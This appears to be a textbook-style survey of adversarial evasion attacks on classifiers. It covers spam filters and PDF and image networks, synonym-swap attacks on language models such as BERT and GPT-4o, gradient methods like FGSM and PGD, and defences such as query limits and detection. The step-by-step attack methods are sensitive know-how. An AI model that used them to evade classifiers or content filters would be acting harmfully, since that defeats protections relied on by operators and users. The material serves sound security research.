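For images the size of those Xu and colleagues attacked, the l_2 bound on the number of queries needed to come within a factor of two of the MAC has more than 16,000 digits. Their attacks still found small changes within a few thousand queries. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to an attacker who wants a guarantee against every possible convex malicious class.

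In the proof, the malicious class looks like a ball centred on x^A. If it is a ball, any benign input on its surface is already optimal. The attacker uses all those queries to rule out a ball with a slice missing, where benign inputs closer to x^A lie in a direction the attacker has not tried. An attacker who only needs to stay within a norm budget can skip this check if the benign input already found is within that budget.

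A classifier whose decision region has a slice missing would be well protected, since small changes could evade it but would be very hard to find. Trained networks don't seem to have such hidden weak points. The boundary near a typical image is often fairly flat, and GeoDA, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues compare, depends on this. When the boundary is flat, the attacker can use the labels around a single boundary point to work out which direction to move. Neighbouring pixels also tend to need changes in the same direction, so the attacker can test them in blocks.

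The direction doesn't have to be very accurate either. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks fooled more than 70 percent of images after finding the right direction for only the 20 to 30 percent of pixels with the largest gradients, meaning those that most strongly affect the network's error. But they also calculate that, for a CIFAR-10 image, it would take about 15 trillion random patterns to guarantee even odds of a slight match with the gradient.

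### Limiting and detecting queries

An operator can limit how many queries each user sends. This would have hampered the active word-list attacks on Lowd and Meek's spam filters, which took more than 3,000 test messages. Against image classifiers, the effect depends on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label. A limit of 500 queries per image would have stopped about 86 percent of the chosen-label attacks by Yuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but only 8 percent of the any-label attacks by Liu and colleagues on ImageNet. One version of the any-label attack succeeded on 37 percent of images with only ten queries. A limit that low would make most services useless to honest customers, and an attacker could still evade it by opening more accounts.

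Query limits look more useful for a classifier that is already hard to evade. Yuan and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, and their success rate within 5,000 queries fell from 81.0 to 5.7 percent. Most of that protection came from the training, however, since raising the limit from 500 to 5,000 queries increased the success rate only from 1.9 to 5.7 percent.

Another approach is to detect the attack from its queries, since a label-only search submits many nearly identical inputs and ordinary users rarely do. The Blacklight system stores a fingerprint of each recent query and raises an alarm when too many match. Liu and colleagues tested it with a budget of 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected at least 95 percent of the runs of every earlier attack, usually within about ten queries, and more than three quarters of the runs of the standard version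 of their own attack. But it never detected a randomised version whose queries resembled each other less, and that version fooled the classifier on more than 40 percent of images. Such detection therefore stops attackers who use published tools unchanged, but probably not those who know about the detector and adapt to it, although the evidence on adaptive attackers comes from only one test of one detector.

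### Choosing between classifiers at random

Besides limiting how well an attacker can copy the classifier, randomising may make an attack fail outright. Vorobeychik and Li asked how a defender should divide the work between two classifiers, A and B, which disagree on a share Δ of inputs, if A is used with probability p. In their model, an input designed to evade A always gets past A, and gets past B with probability 1 − Δ. The attack therefore succeeds with probability

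p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ

An attack designed for B succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker will target whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender does best by using each with equal probability, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

This helps the defender only a little. If the classifiers disagree on 10 percent of inputs, the attack still works 95 percent of the time. More accurate classifiers help even less, because they disagree less often. If each is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, they disagree on at most 2 percent, and the attack works at least 99 percent of the time.

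The model may underestimate the benefit of randomising, because it assumes B is as likely to agree with A on the attacker's input as on an ordinary one. An input built to exploit A's mistakes might fail against B much more often. But Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an input that evades both classifiers will always succeed. A spammer whose message evades only one of them can also send it again, hoping that classifier is chosen.

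Vorobeychik and Li reach a different conclusion for indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker alters many inputs without tailoring each one to a classifier. Randomising between classifiers then does little to weaken the attack, and it means using the less accurate classifier some of the time, so the defender should usually use only the more accurate one. They think spam tends to be indiscriminate, while phishing messages written for a particular victim are closer to targeted attacks.

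They also tested randomisation on the Enron emails. They split the features into two sets, trained a filter on each, and chose between the filters at random for each message. This made the attacker's copy noticeably less accurate when the filters had little training data. With more data, the two filters became more accurate and more alike, and most of the advantage disappeared.

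## Li and Vorobeychik: replacing one feature with another

The searches described so far all measure the attacker's loss as a distance from the ideal instance. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" changes two features, one for each word, so the uniform l_1 cost is 2. Replacing "money" with "giraffe" has the same cost, although it would ruin the advertisement. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, made this objection to Lowd and Meek's cost function, which later work on evasion had adopted with small variations. Their term "feature cross-substitution" means replacing one feature with another that achieves essentially the same end.

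A spammer can replace a word with a synonym, misspell it (“claerance” for “clearance”), or put a zero in place of the letter “o”. Substitution also works outside email. On a Unix computer, the commands “cp file1 file2” and “cat file1 > file2” both copy a file, so a detector that learns to recognise malicious scripts by the first command will miss a script that uses the second.

### An attacker with two budgets

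Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious message in the data as the ideal instance of a separate attacker, because a spammer chose to send it. Each attacker then looks for the message closest to its ideal that the filter labels benign, within two budgets. The query budget, B_q, limits the number of test messages, since each test may mean sending a real batch of email. The cost budget, B_c, limits how far the message can move from the ideal one, since a message changed too much no longer serves the attacker's purpose.

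When the queries run out, the attacker compares the cheapest disguise found, x′, with the cost budget:

- If c(x′, x^A) ≤ B_c, the attacker sends x′.
- Otherwise, the attacker sends the ideal instance x^A unchanged.

If a disguise exceeds the budget, the attacker instead sends a message that the filter will block, because the disguised message would achieve nothing even if it were delivered. This rule resembles the one in Dalvi and colleagues' game, except that this attacker can also fail by running out of queries before finding a disguise within the budget.

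### A cost function that allows swaps

To account for substitution, Li and Vorobeychik give each feature i an equivalence class F_i, the set of features that can stand in for it. The cost function becomes

c(x′, x^A) = Σ_i min a_i |x′_j − x^A_i|, over all j in F_i for which x′_j ≠ x^A_j

Here a_i is the importance of feature i to the attacker. For each feature i, the function compares the original value with the new values of the changed features in its class, and counts only the smallest difference. If every class contains only one feature, the function reduces to the l_1 cost.

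Suppose "money" and "cash" form a class, both have an importance of 1, and the ideal message contains only "money". Replacing "money" with "cash" changes the value for "money" from 1 to 0 and the value for "cash" from 0 to 1. Each word's original value matches the other word's new value, so both words contribute 0.

| Message | "Money" | "Cash" | l_1 cost | Substitution cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
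| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Money" deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Cash" added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Cash" for "money" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The formula needs the convention that an unchanged feature adds nothing to the total. Without it, the minimum is undefined when nothing in a feature's class has changed, because there are no values to minimize over. Also, if the ideal message contains both "money" and "cash" and the spammer deletes only "money", the formula read literally would add an amount for "cash" as well, although the spammer hasn't changed it.

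Allowing substitution can lower the MAC from 8 to 1 in the toy filter with costs of (8, 2, 1, 1). The lowest-cost evasion with whole words was to delete "lottery", at a cost of 8. If "raffle" can replace "lottery", the spammer can make that swap at no cost, and the message still advertises a draw. The swap lowers the score from 6 to 3, and adding "agenda" at a cost of 1 lowers it to 2.

To simulate this attacker, Li and Vorobeychik adapted Lowd and Meek's search, which starts from a legitimate message and undoes changes until it can get no closer to the spam. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) explain in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, an extended version of the paper, that the adapted search leaves matched swaps in place because undoing them would not reduce the measured distance from the spam.

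### Why dropping features helps the attacker

Developers routinely train classifiers on only some of the available features, which makes the models less likely to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new data. But a dropped word has no effect on the score, so a spammer can replace a kept word with a dropped synonym and preserve the meaning without adding to the score. In the toy filter, replacing "lottery" with "raffle" leaves the message blocked at a score of 3, because "raffle" has a weight of 1. If the developers had left "raffle" out and kept the other weights the same, the same swap would lower the score to 2 and the message would pass.

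Common selection methods tend to drop these words. In their experiments, Li and Vorobeychik ranked each word by the difference between the share of spam and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word that appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate mail scores 0.19. A rarer synonym that appears in 2 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of legitimate mail scores 0.019. Naive Bayes would give both words the same weight, because each is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, but the rarer one ranks far lower.

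Statisticians usually divide a classifier's errors into bias, which comes from a model that is too simple, and variance, which comes from overfitting. Li and Vorobeychik propose evasion as a third source of error. Removing features reduces variance but can increase evasion, so a developer who ignores attackers will remove too many.

### How many features to keep

They tested this on two email datasets and one dataset of internet advertisements, using five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the test on five different splits of the data.

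| Data | Training examples | Test examples | Balance | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | Equal spam and legitimate | 5 to 1,000, from 3,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 | 289 | Five legitimate per spam | 5 to 500, from 1,000 |
| UCI advertisements | 476 | 119 | Four advertisements per non-advertisement | 5 to 200, from 200 |

Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on each collection: naive Bayes, a neural network, and two support vector machines, one with a flat boundary and the other with a curved one. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The simulated attackers could treat words that differed by at most two letters as equivalent.

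For each classifier, Li and Vorobeychik found the smallest number of features at which the error reached its minimum. That number tended to be higher with an attack than without one, whichever cost function the attacker used. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. Substitution could raise the error further, and the error rose again when the 2018 experiments allowed changes of three or four letters.

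The letter rule, however, only crudely approximates which words an attacker could substitute. It treats "cash" as equivalent to "cost", which differs by two letters, but not to "money". Taken literally, a limit of four letters makes all four-letter words equivalent. Some of the extra error from larger classes may therefore come from swaps that would spoil a real message.

### What the reviewers doubted

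NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, also published its reviews. They were favourable overall, but one reviewer could see no increase in the best number of features in most of the plots, and asked whether the third type of error existed. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the error curves were often flat near the minimum, and that the increase became visible if one always chose the smallest number of features that reached the minimum. They added, "we do not claim universality," and pointed to a case in which evasion did not affect how many features to choose.

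This reply only partly answers the objection. On a flat curve, a tiny difference in error can move the minimum a long way, so the shift may matter little in practice. An operator needs to know how much error the extra features prevent. The experiments establish that evasion can greatly increase the error, but the case for keeping more features is weaker.

Another reviewer noted that allowing substitutions didn't seem to hurt the classifiers much more than the ordinary distance cost did at the same budget. Li and Vorobeychik agreed that the difference was fairly small with changes of one or two letters. They said it was usually largest at a budget of 5, because attackers with much smaller budgets failed under either cost function and those with much larger budgets succeeded under either.

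The reviewers also asked when a message becomes so altered that even gullible readers would ignore it. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the cost budget and the choice of equivalence classes should account for this. But a spammer could replace every word in a message using only swaps with a cost of 0, which the budget can't limit, so only the choice of classes can keep the message from changing too much.

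### People as attackers

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to edit spam and phishing emails. Each participant had 20 attempts per task to get an email past a naive Bayes filter with 500 word features. Participants earned more for an email that passed if it stayed closer to the original. The experimenters measured closeness by the l_1 cost in some tasks and by the substitution cost in others, where WordNet synonyms and changes of one or two characters counted as equivalents.

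On a normalised scale from 10 to 100, the average score was 24.02 under the l_1 cost and 30.06 under the substitution cost. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since an edit's substitution cost is never higher than its l_1 cost. When the filter randomly reversed its answer 10 percent of the time, the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 19.98 and 20.58. Ke and colleagues suggest this is because participants made fewer substitutions when the filter's answers were unreliable.

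Synonyms made up less than 3 percent of all edits, while character substitutions made up more than 45 percent. Some of these substitutions were probably accidental, because many short words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22 percent of the two-character substitutions produced strings that aren't in the dictionary, so many participants evidently misspelled words on purpose. The letter rule in the 2014 experiments may therefore match what people do better than a list of synonyms would.

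The experiment also provides separate evidence for keeping more features. Participants did worse on emails in which a larger share of the words were features of the filter. In Ke and colleagues' statistical model of the noisy filter, raising that share by 10 percentage points roughly doubles the odds that the filter blocks a submission. However, the experiment used only ten emails, and some may have been harder to disguise for other reasons.

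### Merging equivalent features

Li and Vorobeychik's simpler defence is equivalence-based classification. Developers sort the features into classes and train the classifier on one combined feature per class, which records whether any member is present. If the toy filter combined "lottery" and "raffle", replacing one word with the other would leave the feature vector unchanged. If the features count words, the combined feature can record the total for the class.

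Li and Vorobeychik tested the defence against attackers with a cost budget of 5 and a query budget of 5, and then with budgets of 20 and 10. On the Enron emails, it often had a much lower error rate than two versions of an existing method designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error rate there. A second defence, which trains the classifier on a model of the attacker's response, did better than the alternatives on all three collections. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters took thousands of queries, so these tests give little evidence of how either defence would perform against a patient attacker.

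Li and Vorobeychik conclude that how well merging works depends on the data. One likely reason is that merging discards information, and the loss is worse when the merged words have different meanings. A filter that treats "cash" and "cost" as the same feature can't learn that one is more common in spam.

Grouping words by spelling also involves arbitrary choices. "Cash" is two letters from "cost" and "cost" is one letter from "most", but "cash" and "most" differ by three. If the attacker can swap words that differ by at most two letters, a developer must either put all three in one class, even though "cash" and "most" are too far apart, or separate a pair that the attacker can swap. Synonyms cause the same difficulty, because a word with two meanings can have two unrelated sets of synonyms.

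### Choosing a small set of features more carefully

Some operators need a small set of features, for example because they process a lot of mail in real time. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, looked for a set of fixed size that is harder to evade. Their method chooses the set θ of m features that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack. S is the average number of changes that a malicious example needs to evade a classifier trained on those features, and λ sets the weight of S. One version starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most increases G + λS. This is slow because each candidate requires training a classifier and simulating attacks on it, but developers can do it before they deploy the filter.

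In a test on spam, Zhang and colleagues started with 500 words and selected subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 for a linear support vector machine. They set each filter to block 1 percent of legitimate mail and let the attacker change up to 20 words per message. Without an attack, their method did not differ significantly from ordinary selection based on accuracy alone. Under attack, filters that used their method always caught significantly more spam than filters with the same number of features chosen in the ordinary way, whether the attacker knew the filter or had only a surrogate trained on 500 emails.

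The advantage is limited, since even an attacker with a surrogate could evade the filter almost every time by changing 20 words. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on malicious PDF files. The features were counts of 114 structural keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords. The method usually performed better, but the results varied more, and the difference was often not statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier.

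Zhang and colleagues' results don't conflict with Li and Vorobeychik's. Zhang and colleagues compare different feature sets of the same size, while Li and Vorobeychik compare sets of different sizes chosen by one rule. Both could be right that ordinary feature selection makes evasion easier, and Zhang and colleagues cite the 2014 paper as evidence that it does. A developer could apply both findings by keeping more features and choosing them with attacks in mind.

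Zhang and colleagues, however, measure S by the l_1 distance, so swapping a word for a synonym counts as a change even if the synonym isn't a feature. A feature set that looks secure by this measure could omit the synonyms of every word in it, and a spammer who used those synonyms would lose almost nothing. Calculating S with the substitution cost would address this, but they don't test this in their experiments.

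### Synonym attacks on language models

Modern text classifiers don't usually discard words in the way Li and Vorobeychik described. A language model turns every word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how people use that word or piece. Synonyms have similar embeddings, which should make swapping them less effective. But similar inputs can still fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and an attacker can try many combinations of swaps.

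TextFooler, a well-known attack from 2020, uses the model's confidence scores. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its three steps:

1. The attacker removes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls, to find the words that matter most.
2. For each important word, the attacker finds candidates with similar embeddings.
3. The attacker replaces words in order of importance until the label changes.

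Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present an attack for someone who sees only the classifier's labels. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then searches for a version closer to the original by trying other synonyms and restoring original words. Lowd and Meek's search method for yes-or-no features similarly started beyond the boundary and moved back. Unlike theirs, the new attack chooses edits partly at random, favouring fluent text and positions where changes have flipped the label before. The table shows its results against BERT on 500 texts from each collection.

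| Texts | Average length in words | Query budget | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 50 | 91% | 14.0% |
| | | 150 | 95% | 12.1% |
| News (AG) | 43 | 100 | 78% | 14.3% |
| | | 300 | 88% | 12.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 97% | 8.2% |
| | | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 400 | 87% | 4.2% |
| | | 1,000 | 93% | 3.7% |

The attack also worked against larger and newer models. With the smallest query budgets, it succeeded against one of OpenAI's GPT-4o models on about 70 percent of the short film reviews and half of the Yelp reviews. It had to change about a fifth of the words, compared with 14 and 8 percent against BERT.

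Ten volunteers read 50 texts altered by these swaps from each of two collections. They gave the correct label 90.6 percent of the time for the long film reviews but only 70.4 percent for the short ones. Guo and colleagues don't report how the volunteers did on the original texts, but GPT-4o's accuracy on the short reviews fell from 91.5 percent for the originals to 66.2 percent for the altered versions. Changing two or three words in a 20-word review can evidently alter its meaning, so a cost of 0 is too low for many of these swaps.

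Recent work often keeps the equivalence classes but adds a limit on the total change. In *SEP-Attack* (2026), the attacker may replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms only if the distance between the original and altered texts stays within a budget ε. *S-GBT* (2026), a defence paper, sets no such limit. It aims to prove that a classifier's label stays the same even if an attacker replaces every word with any member of its synonym set, which contains the nearest words by embedding. A 20-word review with eight synonyms for each word has 9^20 possible versions, or about 12 quintillion, too many for a defender to check one by one. *CluCERT* (2025) instead certifies large language models by counting how many words an attacker can replace before the guarantee fails.

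Recent evidence on spam itself is thinner. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which swapping and inserting words lowered the confidence of BERT spam filters by up to 30 percent, which is not necessarily enough to change a label. It also cites another in which accuracy fell from 96 to 78 percent on spam written by ChatGPT. A spammer with a language model can reword a whole message at once, and no list of equivalent words will cover such changes.

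Some current models seem to resist single-word swaps. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym substitution and similar edits "barely move" Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence. The benchmark instead tests Jev against attackers who write the description of the situation it judges.

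## Gradient attacks on a known or copied classifier

An attacker who has the model can calculate how the score would respond to a small change in any feature, rather than finding out by trial and error as synonym attacks do. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one per feature. For a neural network, computing it takes one forward pass, which produces the score, and one backward pass, which calculates the rate of change for every input value. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who saw only labels, might need 20 queries per feature to learn as much about a linear classifier.

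In 2013, Biggio and colleagues described a gradient attack on any classifier with a differentiable score, meaning one that changes smoothly enough to have a slope. Earlier methods had covered only linear classifiers and those with a convex class.

### Following the slope

Biggio and colleagues use the budget form of the attacker's problem. If g(x) is the score and x^0 is the original malicious sample (the ideal instance), the attacker wants to

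minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x^0) ≤ d_max

where d measures distance and d_max is the budget. The attacker starts at x^0 and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance in the opposite direction, which is the direction in which the score falls fastest.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from x^0, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This step is called projection.
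4. Stop when a step no longer improves the result by more than a small amount.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w at every point, so the attack never has to change direction. For a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary, the score is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples. A common similarity measure is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²). With this kernel, each training example x_i adds a term to the gradient that points towards or away from x_i and fades quickly with distance.

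Some features, such as word counts, can take only whole-number values. In that case, the attacker picks the neighbouring permitted point whose direction from the current point is closest to the direction of steepest descent.

### Staying close to benign examples

Gradient descent on the classifier's score can fail to find an input that evades detection. A nonlinear score can have local minima, points where every small change raises the score, and the search can get stuck at one while the classifier still labels the input malicious. The search can also move into a region with no training examples, where training did not constrain the score. An attacker working from a surrogate has particular reason to avoid such regions, because the surrogate's score there may differ greatly from the target's.

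Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards the attacker for moving towards known benign examples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − x_i)/h), over n benign examples x_i

The kernel k is largest when x is close to x_i, h determines how quickly it falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The main experiment used k = exp(−d/h), where d is the distance between x and x_i, with h = 10, λ = 500 and n at most 50. With these settings, the nearest benign examples have by far the most influence. When n = 50, moving one unit closer to a benign example 10 units away improves the objective by about 0.39, compared with 0.007 for one 50 units away.

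The first test used a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the extra term, the attack turned a 3 into an image that the SVM reliably labelled 7, though it looked little like one. With the term, the result looked like a blend of the two digits, and the SVM's score fell more slowly.

### A test on malicious PDF files

In the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues randomly split 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files into training and test sets of 500 files each. They did this five times and averaged the results. The features counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only increase the counts. They measured distance with the l_1 norm, so d_max was the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add, which they varied from 0 to 50.

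They set each detector to block 0.5 percent of benign files. That is only one or two of the roughly 250 benign files in a test set, so the threshold must have varied a good deal between splits.

One version of the attacker had the full model. The other knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the model nor its training data. This second attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the developers had used, labelled them by querying the target classifier, and trained a surrogate on them. Using the files' true labels worked about as well, because the target classified almost all of them correctly.

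An attacker with the full model could almost always evade the linear SVMs by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Since the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files. A detector that recorded only whether a keyword was present would have stopped this repetition, although the attacker could still have added other keywords. SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade than linear ones.

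The surrogate attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those using the full model. Rewarding closeness to benign files made the attack on linear SVMs less successful because it made the attacker's path less direct. But it helped against some RBF classifiers, where the plain search had got stuck in local minima.

### Why neural networks looked safer

The neural networks seemed much more secure than the SVMs. For most malicious files, the plain gradient search stopped after a few steps without evading the networks. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the networks' score, which was almost flat over large regions.

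Their networks produced a raw score h(x) and then squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The slope of g therefore contains the factor

g(1 − g)

At the decision boundary, where h = 0 and g = 0.5, this factor is 0.25. For a file that the network confidently labels malicious, with h = 10, it is about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller. The attack takes steps of fixed length, so a small gradient doesn't shorten them, but each step barely lowers g, and the search stops when progress is that slow.

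This protected the networks from one search method, but an attacker could get around it. When Biggio and colleagues added the pull towards benign files, the search had a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and it evaded the networks far more often. Minimising h instead of g should also help, because lowering h always lowers g, and the slope of h doesn't contain the factor g(1 − g). But the networks' hidden units also had sigmoids, so this would not have removed every flat region.

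### From PDF files to photographs

Szegedy and colleagues used gradients on image networks in the same year, looking for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. This least-cost problem is hard to solve directly for a deep network, so they replaced it with one of the penalty type. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it minimises

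c‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′)

while keeping every pixel of the altered image x′ between 0 and 1. The loss measures how far the network is from giving the chosen label, and c sets the importance of staying close to the original x. The attacker solves this for various values of c and keeps the closest image that works. The solver, L-BFGS, uses past gradients to estimate how the slope itself is changing.

All this took a lot of computing. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

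x′ = x + ε × sign(∇_x J(x, y))

Here J is the training loss, which rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label y, and ∇_x J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best change within an l_∞ budget for a linear classifier with two classes, and also for a network if the loss is linear around x.

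The table gives the error rates this one step caused and the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers. A maxout network is a type of neural network built from linear pieces.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
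| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

### How linear is a network?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, so many small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier with many features. Many researchers had suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

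This is easiest to see in networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which designers choose because they make networks easier to train. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network computes a linear function of the pixels, so the arithmetic of the toy spam filter applies. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the fast gradient direction, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions of the space of images rather than isolated points, which would help explain why a single crude step can find them.

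The RBF network in the table partly supports the argument. It is strongly nonlinear and has high confidence only near examples it has learned, so its confidence fell sharply under attack. But it still mislabelled more than half of the images. The linear explanation accounts well for why a single step succeeds, but attacks that allow for curvature do better.

### One large step or several small ones

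A small example shows what goes wrong with a single step. Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier's score is

g(x) = x_1 + 10(x_2 − 0.4)²

The classifier labels an image malicious if its score exceeds 0.45. The attacker starts at (0.60, 0.50), where the score is 0.70, and may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.2.

The slope is 1 for the first pixel and 20(x_2 − 0.4) for the second, which is 2 at the starting point. Both are positive, so the fast gradient step lowers both pixels by 0.2, to (0.40, 0.30). The new score is 0.40 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.50, and the attack fails. The first pixel moved in the right direction, but the second overshot its best value of 0.4 and ended up as far from it as before.

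The attacker can instead take several steps of 0.15, recalculating the slope each time. The first pixel may not fall below 0.40, and the second must stay between 0.30 and 0.70. Projection under an l_∞ budget moves any pixel that has gone past its limit back to that limit.

| Step | Slope signs | Before projection | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.700 |
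| 1 | +, + | (0.45, 0.35) | (0.45, 0.35) | 0.475 |
| 2 | +, − | (0.30, 0.50) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.500 |
| 3 | +, + | (0.25, 0.35) | (0.40, 0.35) | 0.425 |

The third step succeeds. Under an l_2 budget, projection scales down the whole change instead. A change of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so with a budget of 0.2 the attacker multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 and gets (0.12, 0.16).

This method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in terms of the loss:

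x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α × sign(∇_x L(x^t, y)))

Here Π is projection onto the permitted region, and α is the step size. The sign is positive because the attacker raises the loss instead of lowering a score. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the attack from several such points.

Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist them. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network correctly labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered images, 56.1 percent after a single fast gradient step, 50.0 percent after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 percent after 20.

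A search that only moves uphill could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few images, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their evidence can't rule out rare points with a much higher loss. The evidence also comes from networks whose gradients were informative.

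### Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest change, with separate attacks for l_0, l_2 and l_∞. They paid particular attention to what the attacker should minimise. A network's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Their attack works with the logits. In the form that Chen and Liu give, the attacker minimises

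‖δ‖ + λ × max(largest other logit − target logit + κ, 0)

Suppose a network's logits for an image are 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", and the attacker wants the label "dog". With κ = 0, the second term starts at λ × 3 and falls to 0 once the "dog" logit equals the "cat" logit. After that, only the size of the change matters, so the attack moves back towards the original image and ends at the decision boundary. With κ = 2, the second term stays above 0 until "dog" leads by 2, which requires a larger change but gives a safer margin.

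The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest λ for which the attack succeeds. A change of variables expresses each pixel as a function that stays between 0 and 1, so the attack needs no projection.

Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Their attacks succeeded on every image, with or without the defence. On one ImageNet network, they could produce wrong labels by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change too small to see.

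### What each type of attack reports

PGD and Biggio's attack have a fixed budget, while those of Szegedy and of Carlini and Wagner look for a minimum norm. A test with a fixed-budget attack gives a single success rate, or its counterpart, robust accuracy (the share of images still labelled correctly). A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so the tester can calculate robust accuracy at any budget without running the attack again. For example, if four images need changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, robust accuracy is 50 percent at ε = 0.03 and 25 percent at ε = 0.06.

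A successful attack proves that some change evades the classifier, but an attack can also fail when such a change exists. The distances found are therefore upper bounds on the smallest distance needed for evasion, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Transfer from a surrogate to the target

An attacker who doesn't have the model can compute gradients on a surrogate and send the resulting input to the target, as in the PDF test. This often works because the surrogate only has to give roughly the right direction. If we ignore limits on the features in the toy spam filter, changing each one by 0.5 in the right direction closes the gap of 4. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for "raffle", each unit of change lowers the score by 4 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 6 instead of 8. The attack can still succeed, but the attacker has to change each feature by about 0.67,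 a third more than before.

Different classifiers trained for the same task tend to have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this is because networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They tested the idea by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a linear classifier and a strongly nonlinear RBF network. Among images that both the maxout network and the other classifier mislabelled, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 percent of the time. The difference fits the explanation, although 54.3 percent is still high for such a different kind of classifier.

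Combining several networks doesn't prevent transfer either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks and combined their outputs. Attacks designed for the whole group caused a 91.1 percent error rate, and attacks designed for only one member still caused 87.9 percent.

The match between surrogate and target can matter a great deal, however. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using several sources of gradients:

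| Attack | Gradients from | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | The target itself | 46.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | A copy trained in the same way | 78.7% |

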